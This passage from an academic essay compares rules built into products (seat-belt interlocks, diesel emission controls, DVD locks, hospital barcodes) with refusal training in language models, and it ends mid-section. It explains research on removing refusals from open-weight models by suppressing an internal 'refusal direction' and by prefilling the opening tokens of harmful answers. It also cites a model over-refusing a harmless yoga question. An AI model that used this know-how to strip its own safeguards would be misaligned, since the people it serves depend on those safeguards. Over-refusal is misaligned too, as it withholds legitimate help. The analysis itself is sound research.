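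Intended values can get lost long before an object has users. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Nearly everyone in that field wants to prevent exploitation, but they differed over what this required because police, companies and survivors' groups understand evidence and harm differently. Some ethical concerns became part of the systems, while others were narrowed, postponed or dropped. Much depended on choices that looked purely technical. For instance, a developer who treats certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking will also flag consensual sex workers.

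Suppose now that a company publishes a model that refuses to help with malware, and that somebody alters a copy until it complies.

| | Model as released | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended value | The maker wants to prevent harm | The person who altered it wants a model that answers, for good reasons or bad ones |
| Embodied value | Training has given the model a tendency to refuse | The tendency is gone, and the copy has been redesigned to comply |
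| Realized value | Some attackers get no help, some get it elsewhere, and some harmless users are turned away | Some attackers get help, and so do some researchers whom the refusals had obstructed |

On van de Poel's account, the alteration doesn't prove that the original never embodied the norm, just as disconnecting a car's seat-belt sensor doesn't prove that the car never had one. The alteration creates a second object, and the person who made it is both a user of the first object and the designer of the second.

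The account covers what an object can do in suitable circumstances but omits how easily someone can end those circumstances. A refusal that an amateur could remove in an evening and one that withstood a team of experts for a year would both count as embodied. To distinguish them, we also need Hanseth and Monteiro's measure, the effort required to oppose an inscription.

Van de Poel treats an AI system as a combination of technical objects, people, institutions, artificial agents and the technical norms that regulate those agents. Since the system can change after its designers have finished with it, he warns that it may "disembody" values, meaning lose the ones designed into it. He recommends monitoring its effects and continually redesigning it. A company can do this for a hosted model but not for downloaded copies. The hosted service, with its filters and staff, may therefore embody a value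 that the weights alone embody weakly or not at all.

### When users can rewrite the object

Most of this debate concerns people who reinterpret an object or use it in an unexpected way. Someone who holds a model's weights can also change the model itself, which is a harder test for the rival positions. For example, the original model might decline a request that an altered copy answers.

Woolgar and Cooper would predict a dispute over what the alteration was. The maker thinks somebody broke a safeguard, the user thinks somebody repaired an overcautious tool, and nothing in the file can settle which of them is right. Woolgar and Cooper would be right about that, and they could add that people have to decide whether borderline answers count as refusals. Yet the maker, the user and any onlooker all get working code from the altered copy and none from the original. People decide what this difference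 in behavior means and whether it is good, but the changed numbers in the file produce it.

Winner would expect a change in the design to change who can do what, and it does. His claim that flexibility vanishes after the initial choices fits the release of a model better than it fits a refusal trained into it. Winner distinguishes the decision to adopt a technology at all from later decisions about its features. The release is as permanent as Winner thought Moses's concrete structures were, because a company can't recall published weights. The refusal is only a feature, and people can revise it for as long as they can train the model.

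Joerges would look beyond the model file to the rights that govern who may download, alter or share it. Those rights matter a great deal in a hosted service, but an altered copy on a private computer works whether or not its user has a licence. Authorization may still influence what a hospital or a bank is willing to run openly, so his claim still holds for users who have something to lose.

Hutchby's account of affordances easily accommodates the altered copy, since the weights allow retraining by people with the skill and equipment, and a finished copy offers compliance to everyone else. Kline and Pinch would expect users to find purposes that the maker never considered, some of them useful. Importantly, though, their farm families left the car's engine unchanged and could take off the belt and drive to town, whereas people who retrain a model change the model itself, and others can copy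 the result without the equipment for retraining. Verbeek would expect the altered copy to affect its users in ways that the person who altered it didn't intend either, although his theory can't predict which ways.

Akrich's position needs the least revision. She asked both how far an object constrains people and how far they can reshape it, and open weights shift the balance strongly towards reshaping. A norm can be in the object, in the sense that a copy of the model with the norm behaves differently from a copy without it. But it stays there only as long as the people who hold the copy can't or don't want to remove it.

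## What happened when rules were built into products that people own?

Drivers, film buyers and nurses have all used equipment with somebody else's rule built into it, and many found ways around the rule. For most of these products, researchers or officials have counted how many people did so. The counts vary in quality, and there is hardly one for copied films, but they still make it possible to compare what happened to the rules.

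### The car that would not start

The ignition sensor in Latour's seat-belt story was a real federal requirement. American cars of the 1972 and 1973 model years had only a warning light and a buzzer, which drivers silenced by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then required a starter interlock on 1974 models. The engine wouldn't start unless people in the front seats sat down first and then pulled out or buckled their belts.

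NHTSA had done little testing. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of belt technologies, found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock, about 50 percent with reminders alone and 23 percent with neither. The difference between the interlock and the reminders was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

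Many owners did that. Observers working for NHTSA stood at intersections in 19 cities and looked into stopped cars. Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, report that 64 percent of front-seat occupants in 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts in February 1974, and 35 percent did in June 1975. In 1973 cars the figure stayed at around 3 percent. This comparison overstates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt and many people in older cars wore only the lap belt. The share wearing any belt fell from 76 to 43 percent in the 1974 cars and from 27 to 20 percent in the 1973 cars.

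The same researchers had earlier telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. In Westefeld and Phillips (1975), *Safety Belt Interlock System*, 33 percent of drivers reported that somebody had defeated the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor, and another 13 percent got around it without altering it. Nearly one in five had experienced a malfunction, most commonly that the car would not start after the driver had buckled up. About half of those drivers were still driving with the fault. Some people may have disconnected the interlock so that their car would start reliably.

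Skilled third parties, including car dealers, helped owners disable the belt systems that manufacturers had installed. In the later survey, 37 percent of male drivers of 1975 cars said the belt system in their car no longer worked as delivered. These drivers named the dealer as responsible slightly more often than themselves.

The interlock seems to have worked best on drivers without strong opinions about belts and to have had little effect on those who opposed them. Westefeld and Phillips sorted owners of 1975 cars by their attitude to belts. Among the neutral group, 54 percent of those whose cars had an interlock said they usually wore a belt, compared with 15 percent of those whose cars had only a brief light and buzzer. Among opponents, the figures were 9 and 5 percent. The sorting is partly circular, since it used owners' answers about wearing belts in other cars and about tricking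 the system.

For a short period, manufacturers delivered cars with the interlock disconnected and a milder device in its place, a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up. Seventy percent of these owners reported wearing a belt, compared with 50 percent of those with an interlock. Roadside observations of a smaller group gave a similar result, 65 percent against 50. Fewer owners had disabled the light and buzzer than the interlock (20 percent against 36). The cars were not randomly assigned, so the two groups of owners may have differed in other ways.

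Drivers had written to complain about being forced to buckle up, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. Owners could also disable the interlocks they already had, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe*. The short reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars, 13.1 percent of drivers with the reminder wore both belts, against 12.8 percent of those without one. The ban was still in force when the Transportation Research Board wrote its review thirty years later.

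Belt use rose after 1984, when states began to pass laws that required it, and reached 75 percent by the early 2000s. It was 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and 69 percent elsewhere. Laws backed by fines, along with publicity and better belts, succeeded where building the rule into the car had failed. A different kind of interlock may still work. In a later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, about 80 percent of participants accepted a device that blocked the gearshift, but only 32 percent favored one that blocked the ignition, as reported in The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

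### A breath test before every trip

Alcohol interlocks also block the ignition, but authorities impose them on people convicted of drunk driving rather than on everyone. The driver blows into a breath tester, and the engine won't start if the device detects too much alcohol. The device records the tests, and a service center reads the record at regular appointments. A driver can still take another car or get a sober friend to blow, but usually risks a further penalty.

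*Alcohol Ignition Interlock Programmes for Reducing Drink Driving Recidivism* (Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy, 2004) reviewed the controlled studies of these programs. In the one randomized trial, drivers in the interlock program reoffended about a third as often as the comparison group while the device was in the car (relative risk 0.36). The other studies also tended to show less reoffending during that period. None of the studies gave evidence that the benefit lasted after the device was removed.

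Supporters of the seat-belt interlock had hoped that drivers would form a lasting habit, but neither it nor the breath tester appears to have created one. The breath tester still worked for as long as it was in the car, partly because someone read its records and could send the driver back to court. By contrast, nobody checked whether the seat sensor in a 1974 Ford still worked.

### Half a million diesel trucks

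Diesel pickup trucks have filters, catalysts and other equipment to clean their exhaust, and software that controls the equipment and warns the driver when something fails. American law forbids owners to remove or disable this equipment, and forbids anyone to sell or install parts mainly meant to defeat it. Some owners remove or disable it anyway to avoid maintenance costs, save fuel or get more power.

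The Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates, from sales records gathered in the agency's investigations, that more than 550,000 heavier pickups had all their emission controls removed between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15 percent of the trucks originally certified with such controls. Over their lifetimes, the tampered trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. This is equivalent to adding more than 9 million untampered pickups to the roads, although only about 3.8 million diesel trucks of that class and age existed in 2016.

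The estimate could be too high or too low. Confirmed sales accounted for only about 352,000 trucks, or 9 percent, and EPA added the rest by guessing what share of a product's sales its records covered. It also left out 12 product lines it had no figures for, and trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. EPA warns that the total describes its own cases and is not a national rate. About half of the tampering involved trucks no more than three years old, so worn-out equipment doesn't explain many of the cases.

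Truck owners rarely needed to know how to do any of this. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel 'defeat devices' raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that disabled trucks' monitoring software remotely for up to $4,500 each and took in $4.3 million over two years. Even if every customer paid the top price, the business disabled the software on more than 950 trucks. EPA concentrated on such suppliers because there were far fewer of them than truck owners. By late 2020 it had resolved more than 70 civil cases covering over a million devices.

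Federal enforcement then weakened. In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges over these devices but kept the option of civil penalties, as Guillén (2026) reported in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*. In March a court ended one convicted seller's probation early and cancelled its unpaid fines, according to the seller's law firm, Sidley (2026). In July President Trump pardoned nine people, including the owner of the remote service. The prohibition remained law, and a former Arizona health official quoted by Reichley pointed out that a later president could resume enforcement.

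In July EPA also proposed removing a rule built into diesel trucks. Many of these trucks need a fluid that helps break down nitrogen oxides, and they lose engine power if the driver lets it run out. Truckers have long complained about this power cut, which Wolfe (2026) calls troublesome in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, and EPA proposed ending the requirement for it. Eight environmental groups objected in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026). They assumed, rather than forecast, that 2 percent of heavy vehicles would run without the fluid, and calculated that nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles could then be up to 38 percent higher between 2027 and 2055. Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

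### One unlocked copy

The film on a commercial DVD is scrambled, and a player needs a secret key to show it. Manufacturers could get keys only by signing a licence. In *Designed to 'effectively frustrate'* (2006), the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie examines the conditions attached to such licences. "Compliance" rules state what a device may let its user do with a film. "Robustness" rules require the manufacturer to build the device so that its owner can't examine or modify how it enforces the compliance rules. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 then made it illegal in the United States to get round this protection.

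Each part covers a weakness in another. The scrambling is no use if a manufacturer sells a player that ignores the restrictions, so the licence binds manufacturers. The law also binds programmers who never signed the licence. Gillespie worries that ordinary owners who aren't allowed to look inside their own devices lose some of their sense that they can shape them. The makers of the solar lighting kit Akrich studied also tried to keep owners out, but they used non-standard plugs and had no law to back them up.

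Programmers broke the scrambling anyway, and by 2000 software that removed it was circulating online. Some people used it to play discs they had bought on computers running Linux. The film industry's licensing body sued websites that published the code, but it still spread, even on T-shirts.

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers explained why this was likely to happen to any such lock. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assumed that some fraction of users will get any widely sold film, song or program in a form they can copy, that people will copy things when they can and are interested, and that fast connections link them to one another. A lock can then fail altogether even if most customers can't break it, because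 once a single expert unlocks a film, everyone else can get a copy without touching the lock.

Some arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose that breaking the lock costs *C* in time and equipment, and that *N* people use the result. If copying is free, the cost per user is

*C / N*.

If *C* is $100,000, a lone user would have to spend all of it to watch one film and would buy the disc instead. A million users sharing the cost would pay ten cents each. If the studio makes its lock twice as strong, the cost per user rises to twenty cents, which will deter hardly anyone. Money spent on a stronger lock is therefore largely wasted once *N* is large.

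Someone may write the software for a truck only once, but each truck still has to be altered separately, at a cost *r* in labor, parts and risk. The cost per user is then *C / N + r*, which can't fall below *r* however many people take part. Seat-belt interlocks had a low *r* because unplugging a sensor took little work, but somebody had to do it in each car.

EPA found that sellers of altered engine software, which bypassed the manufacturers' controls, generally prevented truck owners from copying it. The software is a file, so owners could otherwise have copied it as freely as films. A buyer typically had to supply the truck's identification number to unlock the product, which then worked on only one vehicle at a time. This copy protection kept the price up and let EPA count trucks from sales. Even without it, an owner who wanted the filters gone would still have had to physically remove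 them.

Copying files also takes some time. In 2002 downloading a film took so long that most people preferred to rent one for a few dollars. Biddle and colleagues also describe how lawsuits targeted the central index of Napster, the first big music-sharing service. As fewer songs appeared in the index, users left. They conclude that even a weak lock can be highly effective if people share only within small, isolated groups, because each group then has to get past it on its own. If only twenty people share the $100,000 cost, each pays $5,000. The law can therefore still reduce *N*, even when it can't protect the lock.

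DVDs sold far better than the industry had hoped, even though their copy protection had been broken. The engineers thought stronger protection might reduce sales, since a locked song is less useful than an unlocked one at the same price. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and cost. The paper argues this case but gives no figure for how many DVD owners copied films, or how many would have bought more discs if they couldn't.

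### When a bypass serves the rule

Most of the bypassing so far has looked like self-interest, but in hospitals the people getting round a rule mostly shared its purpose. To prevent mix-ups, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer warns if they don't match the prescription. The hospital owns the equipment, but the nurse has to make it work at the bedside.

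*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined the use of these barcode systems in five hospitals, drawing on observations, staff interviews and records of overridden warnings. It identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, including smudged labels, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, dead batteries, poor wireless connections and emergencies. Nurses overrode warnings for 10.3 percent of the medicines they recorded. Some kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, on doorjambs or on rings on their belts.

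A nurse who can't scan a chewed wristband still has to give the medicine on time, which is what the system is for. But scanning a spare barcode on a cart doesn't confirm who is in the bed, so the computer will approve the dose even if the nurse is with the wrong patient. Because the same workaround can help one patient and endanger another, counting workarounds doesn't show how many did harm. The list of causes suggests that better wristbands and batteries would prevent many workarounds.

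Vehicle repair raises a similar problem, and American regulators have tried to write the distinction down. A mechanic may have to disable an emission control to mend it. In February 2026 EPA confirmed that someone repairing a farm engine may temporarily take it out of its certified condition, provided they restore that condition before the engine returns to work (Arnold & Porter's *New Presidential Memorandum and EPA Guidance on Vehicle Tampering* (2026)). In June the president told the agency in a memo not to prioritize civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to their original configuration (Marquette's *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars* (2026)). This test depends on the state in which the owner leaves the machine, so it would excuse many repairs but not the trucks in EPA's 2020 estimate.

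### The cases compared

| Case | Does anyone watch the product after sale? | Must each owner repeat the bypass? | Is bypassing illegal? | Did the rule change conduct overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | No | Yes | Not for owners, after Congress acted | Yes, but the effect faded within months |
| DVD copy protection | No, though film companies pursued websites | No, one unlocked copy can supply everyone | Yes in the United States, with exceptions | Unknown |
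| Alcohol interlock | Yes, a service center reads its records | Yes | Usually | Yes, while the device was in the car |
| Diesel emission controls | Rarely | Yes | Yes, but without federal criminal charges since January 2026 | Probably for most trucks, but tampered ones added a great deal of pollution |
| Medication barcodes | Yes, the hospital logs overrides | Yes, at each dose | No, it is a matter for the employer | Largely, with about a tenth of medicines given despite a warning |

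In this small group of cases, people changed their behaviour most reliably where someone kept checking. But the courts and hospitals that checked also had power over the drivers and nurses, who could lose a licence or a job, so these cases can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of that power. They do fit the earlier argument that a supplier has to detect defection and be able to respond to it.

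The share of people who comply can also be a misleading measure of whether a built-in rule works. Drivers who wear seat belts get the protection even if half of all drivers don't wear them. But one diesel truck without emission controls can pollute as much as dozens with them, so a minority of trucks can cancel out much of what the majority achieves. With films, one person who breaks the lock can supply unlocked copies to many others. A refusal in a released model might therefore stay in place for nearly all users and still fail, if the few who remove it are the people it was meant to stop or if they share the modified model.

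For an altered model, *r* is little more than the cost of downloading it and of a computer to run it on. The maker's remaining hope for a technical defense is to make *C* so large that nobody incurs it even once. The size of *C* depends on what refusal training changes inside the model.

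## How is refusal written into a language model?

A language model's refusals come from the same weights that produce its recipes and computer code, so no part of the model corresponds to the seat sensor in a 1974 car. Developers build up refusals by adjusting those weights over several stages of training. How hard the refusals are to undo depends partly on what each stage changes and what it leaves alone.

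### Learning to predict, then to decline

During pretraining, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The quantity it reduces is

−log *p*(next token | text so far),

averaged over the training text. The formula treats a recipe for bread and a recipe for a bomb alike. Developers call the result a base model. It continues text plausibly, but nobody has yet trained it to behave as an assistant.

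Even so, base models sometimes refuse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that opened with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48 percent of these requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90 percent. Both groups refused about 3 percent of harmless requests. Two of the base models were trained on text gathered after ChatGPT's release, which may have contained ChatGPT's own refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on older text and still refused about half the time, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Small changes in wording shift these rates, so they show only that pretraining teaches models to refuse some requests.

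The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, including refusals of harmful requests, and the algorithm raises the probability of each token in those answers. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, applied to different text.

Preference training usually follows. Evaluators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The language model then produces answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A polite refusal to write malware should score higher than working malware. (A common variant, direct preference optimization or DPO, skips the reward model and learns from the pairs themselves.)

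### Reward minus a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze the standard objective for this last stage. The algorithm looks for the model *π* that maximizes

E[*r*(*y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀).

The first term is the average reward *r* over the answers *y* that the model produces. In the second, *π*₀ is the model at the start of preference training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number *β* sets how strongly this movement is penalized. When *β* is large, only changes that raise the reward a lot are worthwhile.

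Without the penalty, the best possible model would give only the highest-scoring answer, over and over. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and in practice it appears as repetitive and less fluent text. With the penalty, the best possible model has a simple form:

*π*\*(*y*) = (1/*Z*) · *π*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*),

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The new model is the old one with the probability of each answer multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

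Suppose the starting model refuses a certain harmful request 20 percent of the time, and a refusal receives a reward of 1 and a harmful answer 0. If *β* is 0.25, the optimal model's odds of refusing are exp(4), or about 54.6, times the starting model's, so it refuses 93 percent of the time. A model that always refused would receive more reward but incur a larger penalty, and its total would be slightly lower (0.598 against 0.615). If the developer lowers *β* to 0.1, the optimal model refuses 99.98 percent of the time. The harmful answers never disappear entirely. If the starting model was twice as likely to give one harmful answer as another with the same reward, the trained model is also twice as likely to give it.

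For ordinary requests, where many answers earn about the same reward, the factors nearly cancel and the model answers much as before. Developers want this because they have paid for a model that can write code and explain chemistry. But it also means that they keep the trained model close to a starting model that has, at most, a weak tendency to refuse. The strength of that tendency depends on earlier training. The starting model has usually seen some refusals during supervised fine-tuning, and even the base models that Kissane and colleagues tested already had some tendency to refuse.

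The formula describes an ideal end point that real training doesn't reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. Early stopping, as well as the penalty, may therefore keep the trained model close to its starting point.

### The first few words of an answer

Training can make a model safer on average in more than one way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined how it had done so in two model families, Llama 2 and Gemma. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The chat version of Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

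These openings accounted for much of the models' refusal. Without them, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions, and the Gemma base model to 85.4 percent. When the researchers started the base models' answers with a short refusal phrase, the harmful share dropped to between 1 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The base models had no safety training, but they had learned from their training text how a sentence that begins with "I cannot" usually continues.

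Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that the base and chat models assigned to each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When given the start of a harmful answer, the chat models continued it more than half the time. They called this shallow safety alignment.

Training that changes only the first token of a harmful answer can look successful because it makes the whole answer much less likely. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first token's probability from 0.8 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 800 times rarer, even if the rest is as likely as before once that token is in place.

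The training objective doesn't prevent a model from learning to decline partway through a harmful answer. A reward model could give a high score to an answer that starts to help and then stops and declines, and the formula for the optimal model would make such recoveries more common. Qi and colleagues think these recoveries rarely occur in training. People who write sample refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In preference training, the model gets scores only for answers it produces, and once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with "I cannot", it produces almost nothing from which it could learn to recover.

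*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason by proving that the training signal almost vanishes at later tokens when they are nearly certain. The signal for a token is roughly the gap between its current probability and one. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, the gap is 0.9 and training changes the weights strongly. If it already gives the twentieth word a probability of 0.98, because the earlier words leave few alternatives, the gap is 0.02 and the weights change much less.

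Real refusals are less predictable than that. Lyu and colleagues measured base models on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and found that the next token's probability climbed steeply after the opening. But they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose, and a probability of 0.5 would still leave half of training's push on that token. Their theorem explains why training favors the opening, but it does less to explain why the effect is so lopsided. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a further cause, that early tokens affect every later prediction and so gather training signal from all of them.

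The pattern has persisted beyond the 2024 models. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as normal in current models, but it isn't inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the difference lasted well past the opening of the response.

### One direction or many?

Other researchers looked for refusal inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of a direction as a way the point can move.

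Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the activations produced by harmful and harmless requests and identified one direction that separated the two. When they suppressed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing a test set of 100 harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

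Kissane and colleagues found the same direction at work in two of their three base models, Gemma 2 and a small version of Qwen. In those two, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. The base and chat versions of LLaMA 1 had less in common, so chat training may have built more of the mechanism in that model.

The single direction now looks like a simplification. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a more powerful search on the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. They also found several directions that worked independently. Two directions at right angles can still interfere in later layers, so the researchers required that removing one direction leave the others unaffected.

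Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it may also be separate processes. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness, which appears as the model processes the request, and another for refusal, which appears just after the request. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't do. They measured how similar the directions for these kinds were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any one of the 11 directions made the models refuse almost everything. The directions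 differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a legal disclaimer, a moral objection or a terse statement of confusion.

Joad and colleagues propose that refusal relies on a core of features common to all refusals and a long tail of specialized ones. Suppressing a single direction usually eliminated only a minority of refusals across the 11 kinds they studied, while suppressing a component common to all of them eliminated 70 to 87 percent. They tested three models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about much larger ones.

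These results qualify the 2024 finding. Arditi and colleagues established that changing one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, which can be true even if refusal also involves other directions. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) accept the single direction as a first approximation and train models so that refusal also depends on other structure.

### The pull of pretraining

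Developers use far less text to teach refusals than to pretrain a model. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this imbalance makes the later training fragile. After a disturbance, the model tends to return to the behavior it learned in pretraining, an effect they call elasticity.

They start from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, because likely passages get short codes. The number of bits therefore measures how well a model fits a dataset. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset *D*₁, which stands for pretraining, a smaller one *D*₂ for alignment, and a still smaller *D*₃ for some later fine-tuning. Their theorem states that as *D*₃ grows, the model's fit to *D*₂ changes faster than its fit to *D*₁ by a factor of about

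*k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|,

where the bars denote the size of a dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiff one stretches less. The size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 2 trillion tokens and aligns it on 200 million, so that *k* is 10,000. Someone then fine-tunes it on 2 million tokens of other text. If this worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, nobody will notice. But the fit to the alignment text would worsen by about 1 bit per token, making each token of a typical refusal half as likely on average. If the developer had used ten times as much alignment data, the same fine-tuning would have worsened that fit by only about 0.1 bits per token, making each token about 7 percent less likely. The sizes are invented and the theorem gives only orders of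 magnitude, so the example illustrates the proportion and is not a forecast.

The proof needs some strong assumptions. It reduces the vocabulary to two tokens, assumes that a model captures patterns perfectly up to a depth that depends on its size, and requires the likelihoods of texts to follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem also treats the model as if it compressed all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another.

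The experiments give partial support. In one, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points of fine-tuning and compared how easily they could be trained forward to the next point or back to the previous one. Going back was easier in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny (a training loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721). In another, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text and then on fewer opposite examples. All the models deteriorated quickly and then leveled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

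In that second experiment, the models trained on the largest number of safe examples also fell fastest. This is awkward for the theory, because in the worked example more alignment data made the loss smaller. Ji and colleagues explain that these models had moved further from their pretrained state, so the pull back toward it was stronger. But the theorem covers only the ratio of the dataset sizes, not the distance a model has moved.

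Other work, including *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), has built on elasticity. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) propose a rival explanation in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They argue that the rebound's strength depends on how aligned the model currently is and how narrow its range of answers has become. In the simplest case, they measure narrowness by adding up the squares of the probabilities of the possible answers. A model that chooses evenly among four ways to begin a refusal scores 0.25, and one that always begins the same way scores 1, so the pull against its refusals is four times as strong. By this measure, having 96 percent of answers open with the same few words would itself be a weakness.

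In this theory, models can also rebound in either direction. A strongly misaligned model is easy to pull back towards safety, and Huang and colleagues conclude that attraction to pretraining alone doesn't explain their results. They also found that models whose safety training had worn off relearned it faster than they had first learned it, so some trace of it must have survived. Their theory assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Both accounts could be true, but developers would need more refusal data if dataset sizes matter most, and more varied refusals if narrowness does.

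### Training for a norm and testing for it

The makers of the lighting kit Akrich studied chose a non-standard plug and knew exactly where it was and what it would keep out. They were wrong about the people who would use the kit. Developers of language models can be wrong about the model itself as well as its users, because they choose examples and rewards, and the training algorithm finds some setting of the weights that does well on them.

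Developers also give the algorithm indirect instructions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that common preference methods define good behavior only as a difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training can widen that difference while making both answers more likely, including the one the developer wanted to suppress. The preferences are also uncertain. In two well-known projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed on only 68 and 72 percent of comparisons.

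Developers therefore learn what they have inscribed by giving the finished model harmful requests and counting the refusals. A model that has learned only to change its opening words can score as well on such a test as one that would also stop halfway through a harmful answer. Researchers noticed this shortcut only when they compared models token by token. This work resembles what Akrich and Latour called de-scription, except that here the designers also need it to read the script in their own product.

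### How thin is the writing?

Critics of refusal training often describe it as superficial or thin. Either word can refer to the few tokens that change, the few internal directions involved, or the small share of training data. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a developer could spread refusal across a whole answer and still have it depend on one internal direction.

"Thinly written" fairly describes what training did to the answers of 2024's chat models, but it is less fair to what the models represent internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signs that a model recognized harmful content grew clearer the further it got into a harmful answer, although they were plain only at special markers that the researchers inserted. Together with the separate harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found, this suggests that recognition of harm runs deeper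 than the tendency to refuse because of it. Hristova and colleagues' image of a norm laid on top also fits badly with base models that refuse before anyone has trained them to. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion, so it may not hold for the biggest models released since.

Arditi and colleagues report that suppressing the refusal direction had little effect on the models' other abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues measured one exception, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, on which the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2's score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. The Polynesian households needed a second circuit to get round their regulator, but a language model can already produce the answer, and refusal training mostly makes it less likely to do so.

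## Who removes refusal from released models, how easily, and why?

Companies that release language models expect other people to train them further. Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommended fine-tuning it for custom products, and in 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. A released model may therefore go through more training before it reaches end users. The people who train it may want to remove its refusals or may never have thought about them.

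### Ten examples

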